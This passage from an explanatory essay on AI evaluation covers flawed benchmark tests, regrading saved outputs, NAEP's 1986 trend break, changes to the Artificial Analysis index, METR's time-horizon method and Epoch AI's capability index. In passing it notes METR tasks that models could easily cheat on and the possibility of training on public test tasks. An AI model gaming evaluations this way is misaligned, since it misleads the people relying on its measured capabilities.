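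The faults make same-date comparisons less reliable because they don't affect all models equally. Two models may write equally good fixes, but only the one that remembers the expected function name will pass. The faults also make progress records less reliable, since the last 15 points or so may reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it couldn't measure the opposite fault, which is tests that accept poor solutions. Such tests are more likely to be among those that models pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The study covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but models passed these at a similar rate to the full set.

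Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review supervised by researchers found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Scale, the company behind the benchmark, released a checked version with 642 tasks in September 2026, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*.

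### Regrading old results

Correcting a faulty test makes comparisons between current models fairer, but new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones. Suppose an old model solved 68 of 100 tasks but scored 60% because faulty tests rejected 8 of its solutions. The evaluator repairs the tests, and a new model scores 76%. The recorded gain is 16 points, but the real gain is 8. If the evaluator saved the code the old model wrote, they can run the repaired tests on it and correct the old score to 68%, even if the company has withdrawn the model.

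This works only when the fault is in the grading. If the evaluator rewrites an unclear task description instead, the old outputs are answers to a different question, and the old model has to try again. Epoch AI had to rerun models in February 2026 for a similar reason, since their old outputs couldn't show what they would have done with better tools. What an evaluator needs to have saved therefore depends on what changes later:

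| Change | How to update an old result | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected tests or a new judge | Grade the old outputs again | Complete outputs, task files and the software to run them |
| Some tasks removed | Recalculate the score | The result of every attempt at every task |
| New description, harness or limits | Run the old model again | Access to the model, the new set-up and all the old settings that still apply |
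| New rules for counting votes | Calculate the ratings again | Every vote, with its date, prompt, outputs and their positions |

METR's study shows how useful saved outputs can be. It had maintainers judge the code changes that models had made in Epoch AI's earlier runs, which had not been scored that way. Arena did something similar in autumn 2026 with its scores for AI agents. One score had measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model got no credit for being right the first time. Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge and said it would publish recalculated results for older data. In October it also replaced its rules for detecting failed commands with a language model that judges each command, and again promised recalculated scores.

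When a model acts as judge, the archive must include its exact version, instructions, settings and individual verdicts. If the company later withdraws the judge, nobody can use it on new outputs, but a new judge can grade the old and new outputs together. Comparing the new judge's verdicts on the old outputs with the archived ones shows how far the two judges disagree. The name of a model or setting isn't enough, because a company can change what the name refers to. Epoch AI, for instance, uses each company's default temperature, so a full archive would need the temperature value in effect on the day of the test.

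For most of its own tests, Epoch AI publishes every exchange with the model, how it scored each answer and how many tokens the model used. It also publishes the task code and plans to record which version each run used. Because the logs contain the questions, visitors must pass a check that blocks bots collecting training data. Epoch AI doesn't publish logs for one mathematics test because of a copyright question, and for another, FrontierMath, it shows only the model's work on ten public problems. An evaluator can keep complete private logs in such cases, but outsiders then can't regrade the results.

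## Changing a test without breaking the record

Saved outputs let an evaluator correct a grading mistake, but they don't help when the tasks have become too easy or out of date. The evaluator then has four options:

| Option | What the evaluator does | What a reader can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps the same tasks and conditions | Old and new results, but only on what the old test measures |
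| Replace | Drops the old test and starts a new one | Results from the same version |
| Overlap | Runs the old and new tests side by side for a while | Results before and after the change, once the gap between versions is known |
| Link | Uses shared models or tasks to put all results on one scale | Any two results on the scale, if the links are sound |

The United States has tried most of these with its national school tests, which began decades before today's AI benchmarks.

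### Two national assessments of the same subjects

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. It is meant to show both what students know now and how that has changed, and these aims conflict. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) explains that the frameworks, which set out what the tests should cover, become outdated unless revised, but "to measure change, assessments must stay the same".

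NAEP's answer is to run two programmes. NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, lists the differences:

| | Main assessment | Long-term trend assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Start of series | Mathematics 1990, reading 1992 | Reading 1971, mathematics 1973 |
| Content | Changes about every ten years to follow the curriculum | Relatively unchanged since 1990 |
| Students | Grades 4, 8 and 12 | Ages 9, 13 and 17 |
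| Usual frequency | Every two years | Every four years since 2004 |
| Questions | Multiple choice, short answers and extended answers | Mostly multiple choice |
| Test time | Two blocks of 25 minutes | Three blocks of 15 minutes |

The main assessment measures how students do on what schools teach now, and states can use it to compare their results. The long-term trend assessment allows comparisons with results from the 1970s. NCES warns against directly comparing scores from the two assessments.

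### The reading anomaly of 1986

NAEP originally used a single assessment for both purposes. Its 1986 results suggested that reading had become much worse in only two years. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) reported that scores had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and improved slightly among 13-year-olds. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the many changes NAEP had made to its procedures. All the 1984 students had taken the test the old way and all the 1986 students the new way, so the existing data couldn't separate a change in the students from a change in the test.

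NAEP officials delayed the results and published them in 1988 without comparing them with earlier years. They also tested more students that year to find out whether the fall was real. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the new data in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). The large fall in the original results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. In the abstract of a later article, Zwick (1992) also attributes it to changes in the order of the questions. So most of the fall wasn't real, though some of it may have been, and the researchers admitted that they didn't fully understand it. NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend report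 again in 1990.

Changes of this kind can affect how students do on a question even though the question stays the same. For example, students may do worse on a question near the end of a booklet because they are tired or out of time. NAEP had already begun to use item response theory, the statistical method behind Epoch AI's capability curve. The method can correct for a test that contains harder questions, but it assumes that a question used in both years was equally hard in both.

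The 1990 report, edited by Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, gives a rule usually credited to Beaton: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also makes the less strict recommendation that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after asking it in two consecutive assessments.

A critic quoted by Education Week (1988) objected to blaming the test, saying that if people look for other explanations whenever something surprising shows up, the assessment is "not doing us much good". This is a fair objection, because a record can't reveal a real fall if its keepers trust it only when it shows what they expected. The 1988 testing was a better response than simply discarding the result. The education department also planned studies to check future changes in how NAEP gave the test.

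### What two programmes can and can't solve

After the anomaly, NAEP split its assessment in two. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how the long-term programme kept the same booklets and procedures, while the main one could follow new ideas about teaching and testing. In 1996 NAEP's governing board proposed to save money by making the main assessment the primary measure of trends. The board dropped the proposal after critics warned that NAEP might lose its long record.

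A test's difficulty can change even when its questions stay the same. Kolen repeats an example from Zwick about a science question on acid rain that appeared on NAEP in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science. A question can also become harder as its content goes out of date. An AI benchmark with fixed questions can likewise become easier through contamination.

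The two programmes also show different rates of improvement. Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, adjusted the main assessment's scores to match the starting average and spread of the long-term ones. They then fitted a straight line to each series, allowing for a jump when NAEP changed its rules on which students to include. In elementary-school mathematics since 1990, scores rose by 1.48 points a year on the main assessment and 0.78 on the long-term one. The two rates also differed significantly in middle-school mathematics, but not in high-school mathematics or in reading at any level.

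Both rates could be correct. The programmes test different samples of students on different content, and if schools put more effort into the newer content, students would improve faster on the main assessment. Beaton and Chromy left differences in content to another study, so their comparison can't confirm this explanation, but it does show that putting two series on one scale doesn't make them measure the same thing.

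The long-term and main assessments can also give different results when comparing groups on a single date. Kolen compared boys' and girls' science scores in 1996, using half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles as a common unit. Among 13-year-olds on the long-term assessment, the median boy was 0.34 units ahead of the median girl. In grade 8 on the main assessment, the lead was 0.13 units. Kolen thought the larger share of multiple-choice questions on the long-term assessment might partly explain the difference.

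Kolen favoured two designs for the future. NAEP could measure trends with the main assessment, running the old and new versions together whenever it made a change, but it would have to limit those changes tightly. Or it could keep a separate long-term assessment and occasionally make small updates to it.

NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* describes how NAEP updated its long-term assessment that year. The revised test replaced outdated material, dropped the tape recordings that had paced students through the questions, and gave extra help to students with disabilities and students still learning English. To keep new scores comparable with earlier ones, NAEP randomly assigned students to the revised test or to a copy of the 1999 test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their average scores must come from the test version or from chance.

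In 2004, 9-year-olds averaged lower on the revised test than on the old one. NCES attributes the differences entirely to the inclusion of students whom the old rules would have excluded. It ends the old series with the 2004 results from the old test and starts the new series with those from the revised test. A drop between the two 2004 results therefore doesn't mean that students got worse that year.

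An evaluator can give both versions of a test to the same AI model, as long as the company still offers that model. A student who takes both may do better on the second because of the practice, but a model keeps no memory of the first unless its harness saves one.

### Replacing the parts of an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, and its makers replace benchmarks as they wear out. The version history from Artificial Analysis shows how quickly this happened in 2026:

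| Version | Month | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) |

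By version 5.0, Artificial Analysis had removed or revised all ten tests in version 4.0. Some remain in a newer form, such as AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know.

The main reason for the early removals was saturation. VentureBeat reported saturation in the three tests dropped in January, which covered academic knowledge, competition mathematics and programming puzzles. The new tests included research-level physics problems and work tasks from 44 occupations. The best score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below on version 4.0. The models were the same, so the whole drop came from the change in the test.

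In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it was saturated. The company still runs the test on new models, so people can continue a record of that skill. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason.

Another reason was to make the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that tests with hidden tasks or answers now made up 40% of the index, double the share in version 4.1. It raised this to 45% with version 4.3, which added 657 private tasks in which a model uses simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Slack.

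The company also said in its September announcement that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. It didn't say for how long. Version 4.1 came out on 16 June and version 4.2 on 4 September, so the list of tests stayed the same for about eleven weeks. This made it easier to compare the summer's new models. After that, users had three different sets of tests in about two months.

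Artificial Analysis (2026) made a small update even during the stable period. In August, it replaced the models that graded three of the tests and moved a fourth test to a corrected version. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The company updated all its published results, so readers could still compare any two models on the current list.

Changing the tests had a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives scores from July for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and a post by Willison implies one from August for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Together with the company's other announcements, these show how five models moved between the summer versions and version 4.3:

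| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |

A record of the leading score would have fallen 10 points, from 63 in August to 53 in September. But on version 4.3, the September leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 53, 2 points more than Opus 5.

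Adding a fixed number of points to the new scores wouldn't repair the record, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. DeepSeek was 4 points behind Kimi in the summer and 8 behind on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same company, by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. These changes are larger than the random error, which Artificial Analysis estimated in January at less than 1% either way.

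### Freezing a rating inside a changing index

One part of the index has no natural maximum. AA-Briefcase gives models long business projects, and judges compare the results in pairs to produce an Elo rating. Such ratings can change whenever a new rival joins. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes a model's rating on the day it adds the model to the index, and converts it to a share of the available points:

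share = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

AA-Briefcase fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000 and rates other models relative to it. The index converts each rating to a share, and a rating of 1500 gives a share of 0.5. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so a model with that rating gets 7.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 85 above GPT-5.6 Sol's, which adds only 0.6 points to its index score by this formula.

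Freezing keeps a model's index score from changing every time a competitor comes out. But two frozen ratings may come from contests with different rivals, and sometimes different judges. In September the company replaced the models that judge these contests and then changed the statistical method behind the ratings. It says the order of the models stayed largely the same. It also reserves the right to change the numbers in the conversion formula as models improve, which would change index scores again.

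The index is good for choosing among current models, and its makers say they update it for that purpose. They also describe it as a way to track AI progress, which requires scores for old and new models on the same version. If they published several models' scores on both the old and new versions at every change, readers could see how much of a drop in scores came from the new tests.

### How METR measures a time horizon

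METR published such a comparison when it changed its tests. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not by how long the model takes. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

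METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It has each model attempt every task several times, and then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of other models' scores.

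The model has an 80% chance of completing a task of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 30-minute tasks 80% of the time.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A different choice of tasks could therefore give a quite different horizon.

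METR fits each model's curve separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizon of an old one. This is useful for a record of progress. The old horizon changes only if METR changes the tasks, their human times, the model's results or the method of fitting the curve, and in 2026 it changed all of these.

### Overlapping two versions of the time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of these long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

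At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing the tasks and the software together could have caused the same confusion as in 1986, when NAEP couldn't tell which change had affected the scores. METR avoided this by running some of the same models in both systems. Its results for OpenAI's o3 show how the two changes can be separated:

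| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, out of five models METR tested in both. On the new tasks, the three models tested had nearly the same horizons in both. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes and most came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

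METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original record. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that were well behind the leaders when they came out, since these would hardly affect the trend. It tested two of the 14 on the new tasks with the old software, just before their developer withdrew them.

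The newer estimates were mostly within the old margins of error, but they moved in different directions:

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
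| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Progress looks faster on the new version because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but it accepts the change because it considers the new set better overall.

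For the longer record, METR joined the two versions, keeping the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using version 1.1 for later models. The doubling time was about 196 days, the same as before. This is reassuring about the long trend, but it isn't a very strict comparison because both calculations use the same estimates for the three early models. METR publishes the data for both versions, so readers can compare models on whichever version includes them.

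### When the longest tasks run out

The new long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 reduced the upper end of the margin from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved so quickly that METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

A horizon is hard to estimate when few tasks are longer than it. According to a METR analysis from March 2026, no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. An estimate of a 12-hour horizon therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve at shorter task lengths, where there is more data. Changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Better results gave a lower score because the original failures on short tasks had made the curve fall more gradually,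 so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

The analysis compared several reasonable choices:

| Choice | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake that made every curve too shallow | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

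METR corrected the mistake on 3 March. The correction changed older models' 50% horizons less than newer models', so comparing an old model's corrected horizon with a new model's uncorrected one would have overstated progress. The other rows are alternatives that METR tried but didn't adopt, and their effects can't simply be added together.

For Opus 4.6, using only private tasks reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model seems to be unusually good at the kind of optimisation work in several of the public tasks, which may explain the drop. Training on those tasks could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that the model hadn't trained on them. The researcher concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. The choice of tasks is still the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and the published margins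 include it.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In August, that was still the latest update listed, and METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Readers can still compare the published horizons below 16 hours, but METR needs longer tasks to measure later models properly.

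### How linking works

Linking lets an evaluator compare models that never took the same test. In a made-up example, model A scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one. Model B comes out later and takes only the new test, scoring 50%. Suppose that both tests have the capability curve described earlier, with a slope of 0.1. A's capability then equals the old test's difficulty, and its score on the new test gives the difference between the tests:

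difference = −ln(0.12 / 0.88) / 0.1 ≈ 20 points

The new test is 20 points harder, so B is 20 points more capable than A. B should score about 88% on the old test, although nobody has run B on it. An evaluator can now compare B with every model that took only the old test.

All these comparisons depend on A. If A did badly on the new test because of its harness, the new test would look harder than it is, and B would look more capable than it is. Having more models with scores on both tests makes the link more reliable. These models are also needed to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed.

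The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes many such links at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provided too few links.

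They started with every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusted all the values to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. Epoch AI has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. According to Epoch AI, it works as follows:

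1. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and change any below 0.001 or above 0.999 to those limits, because the statistical model can't handle exact zeros and ones.
2. Choose possible values for every model's capability and for every benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. Before seeing the scores, the method treats all capabilities within a wide range as equally likely.
3. Use the curve to predict each score, and calculate how probable the actual scores would be if those values were true.
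4. Repeat this to collect at least 4,000 sets of values, in which values that explain the scores well appear more often.
5. Convert every set to the ECI scale, and report each model's average along with the range that contains the middle 90% of its values.

The method uses no release dates, company names or amounts of computing power, so any rise in capability over time in its results isn't built in by assumption.

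### The two anchors

The scores alone can't fix the scale. As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction. Nor would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore needs two anchors, one to set the position of the scale and another to set the size of a unit. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the conversion is:

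ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

For example, the original paper gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65, o3 2.51, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and the original GPT-4 1.60. If that version of Sonnet were anchored at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, o3 would get 130 + 20 × 0.70/0.84, or about 147, and GPT-4 would get 125.

The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it may revisit them. The two anchor models have no margin of error on this scale, although their capability may not be known exactly. Any uncertainty about them appears in the other models' ranges, which describe those models' positions relative to the anchors.

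### Why an unchanged model's score can move

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change another's score. In the example with models A and B, suppose a third model takes both tests, and its scores suggest that the new test is only 16 points harder. The combined estimate of the difference in difficulty might then be about 18 points, which would reduce B's lead over A by 2 points even though neither model has taken another test.

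New results for an anchor model can change other models' scores. If they raised GPT-5's capability from the original paper's 2.65 to 2.75 and the other models' capabilities stayed the same, GPT-5's score would stay at 150 because that score is fixed. o3's score would fall from 146.7 to 144.9, and GPT-4's would rise from 125.0 to 125.5. Anyone who saw only o3's two published scores might wrongly think that it had become worse.

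Epoch AI says such shifts may be slight. As with Arena's ratings, though, a reader comparing an old model with a new one should take both scores from the current table, because those scores were fitted together. To check an old claim about progress, the reader also needs the older set of results.

The time horizon is steadier in this respect because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. The ECI estimates difficulty from models' scores, so it can include benchmarks without human completion times. It can also add harder benchmarks as they appear, without needing tasks that take people several days.

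### One number for many abilities

The ECI assumes that a single capability explains how well a model does on every benchmark. The researchers knew this was false and chose it because they wanted to see whether the simplest method would work. They then checked how far the predictions were from the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, and on those with more than 40 it was 0.81. (R² is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average.)

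Some of the errors were systematic. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One roughly measures general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

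Combining many abilities into one score, as the ECI does, affects comparisons between rival models more than the broad record of progress. A small difference in ECI could mislead a buyer who wants a coding model, because a specialised model can have a low overall score and still be the best at its speciality. Over several years, most abilities have improved together, so one number describes much of the change. The choice of benchmarks can still bias a model's score. If a model good at coding had been tested mostly on coding, the ECI would overestimate its general capability.

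The researchers also compared their scale with METR's time horizons, which they had not used to build it. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that appeared in both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85. Eighteen single benchmarks had enough models for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, so that result may have been luck.

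This is good evidence that the combined scale reflects more than the quirks of a few benchmarks, but weaker evidence about abilities outside software, because METR's tasks are also mostly technical.

Linking also can't remove problems already in the scores. Some of the data came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent conditions, but much of it came from other sources, where the harness could differ from model to model. The original results probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and the curve is almost flat near zero. Because the method uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information.

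## Measuring order, distance and speed

If an evaluator has kept a test fixed, or linked its versions well, old and new scores are comparable. A reader may then claim that a later model is better than an earlier one, that it is better by a certain amount, or that progress is speeding up. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and each requires the scale to have different properties.

A reader needs only the order of the scores to say that one model is better. Any rescaling that gives higher scores higher numbers leaves the ranking unchanged. A claim about the distance between scores needs what *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise in temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit moves the zero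 and changes the size of a degree, but equal steps stay equal. A claim about speed also needs an interval scale, because it compares the distance covered in one year with the distance covered in the next.

### The same scores on different scales

In a made-up example, the best model scores 50% in year one, 70% in year two and 85% in year three. The gains are 20 and then 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. But the scores can also be put in log-odds, the logarithm of successes over failures:

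log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A third option is the average number of tasks per failure, which is 1 / (1 − score):

| Scale | Year one | Year two | Year three | Gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 50% | 70% | 85% | 20, then 15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.85, then 0.89 |
| Tasks per failure | 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.3, then 3.3 |

The order of the models is the same on every scale, but progress slows on the first, speeds up very slightly on the second and speeds up a lot on the third. (If the test had only 100 tasks, chance alone could explain both the slowing in percentage points and the speeding up in log-odds.)

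The right scale depends on the question. If a company pays someone $10 to repair each failed task, the second year's model saves it $2.00 per task and the third year's saves another $1.50, so its savings are growing more slowly. Someone who wants to leave a model working unattended may care more about how long it works between failures. Log-odds suit Epoch AI's capability curve, which uses the same logarithm.

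The apparent shape of progress in chess also depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but that their progress could equally be called exponential. Elo is a logarithm of the strength in the Bradley-Terry model, where a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If a program gains 200 Elo points a year, its strength multiplies by about 3.2 each year. Against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start, its expected share of wins rises from 50% to 76% after one year and 91% after two, so its progress seems to slow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that chess engines may keep getting stronger almost indefinitely, but that beyond a certain strength they can beat any human.

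### Kiela's chart of AI and human performance

One of the best-known public records of AI progress is a chart that Douwe Kiela and colleagues first published in 2021 with Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep renewing. It showed how quickly AI systems were overtaking humans on various tests. Scientists and publications, including an article in *Science*, used it to demonstrate that progress was accelerating. Kiela and three co-authors updated it in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI, and explained how they had rescaled the scores:

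rescaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when AI matches the human score. If humans score 90% on the test in the made-up example, the formula gives different shapes for percentages and log-odds:

| Score | Rescaled from percentages | Rescaled from log-odds |
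|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 70% | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| 85% | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 90% (human) | 0 | 0 |

Both lines start and end at the same values, but the first slows down on the way from 50% to 85% and the second speeds up slightly.

The formula also hides how far AI was from humans at the start. Suppose that on a second test AI starts at 80% and humans again score 90%. A gain of 5 points moves the line by 0.125 on the first test and by 0.5 on the second. The second line is four times as steep for the same gain, which a reader could mistake for faster progress. The formula also hides how little room is left above human level. A perfect score on the first test is only 0.25, so the line has to flatten soon after it passes 0, however much models improve.

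The date on which a line reaches 0 doesn't depend on the scale, because it requires only that AI scored at least as high as humans. According to Kiela and colleagues, the language benchmark GLUE saturated within a year, and its replacement, SuperGLUE, saturated even faster, although it was intended to last longer. This doesn't show that AI was improving faster, since a benchmark takes less time to saturate if AI starts closer to humans on it. The newer lines on the chart were slightly less steep, which Kiela and colleagues attributed to harder benchmarks and to evaluators giving models few or no worked examples.

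### The argument of the Y-axis essay

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects more generally to reading speed from benchmark scores. The argument has four steps:

1. To compare the sizes of gains, or interpret the shape of a curve, scores must be proportional to the thing one wants to measure.
2. Most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, scored by the fraction completed.
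3. The choice of tasks and their weights is often subjective, and it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If the designer has included many tasks of about the same difficulty, a small improvement at that level produces a big jump in the score.
4. Nobody understands this distortion well enough to undo it.

Lizka concludes that such scores can roughly rank models and show when a model first does something, but can't reliably show that progress is slowing or that AI is halfway to some goal.

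The first step is slightly too strong. Claims such as "halfway" or "twice as good" need proportional scores with a true zero, but an interval scale is enough for claims about speed. The third step is hard to dispute, because two tests with different spreads of difficulty can give very different gaps between the same two models.

Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 mathematics problems at the time. A jump of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 problems needed. To find out, one has to look at the problems, and the benchmark then serves more as a collection of test cases than as a measurement. It can even be unclear which of two models is better. Lizka describes one model that solves about 40% of the main problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, and another that solves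 60% and 5%.

The essay's suggested remedies include using natural units, such as the time people save with AI's help or the profit an AI agent makes, and following milestones, such as the first model to complete a certain job. It also suggests putting sample outputs side by side, as Willison does with his pelicans. Readers can compare the samples to see what changed without having to trust a number, but they may still disagree about whether this year's change was bigger than last year's.

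Lizka also accepts lags, which measure how long one group of models takes to reach another's level. In data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, scored 156.2 on the ECI. The first Chinese model to score higher was Kimi K3 in July, with 157.3. The lag is a little over five months, and it would be the same on any scale that ranked the models in the same order. However, that order is uncertain because the two models' margins of error overlap almost completely.

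### Can a scale earn its units?

One reply to the essay is that the units of a capability scale may be meaningful, even though nobody can observe them directly, if each extra point reliably predicts the same change in something people care about. Lizka is sceptical that combining many benchmarks helps, because they may share the same distortions, and 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

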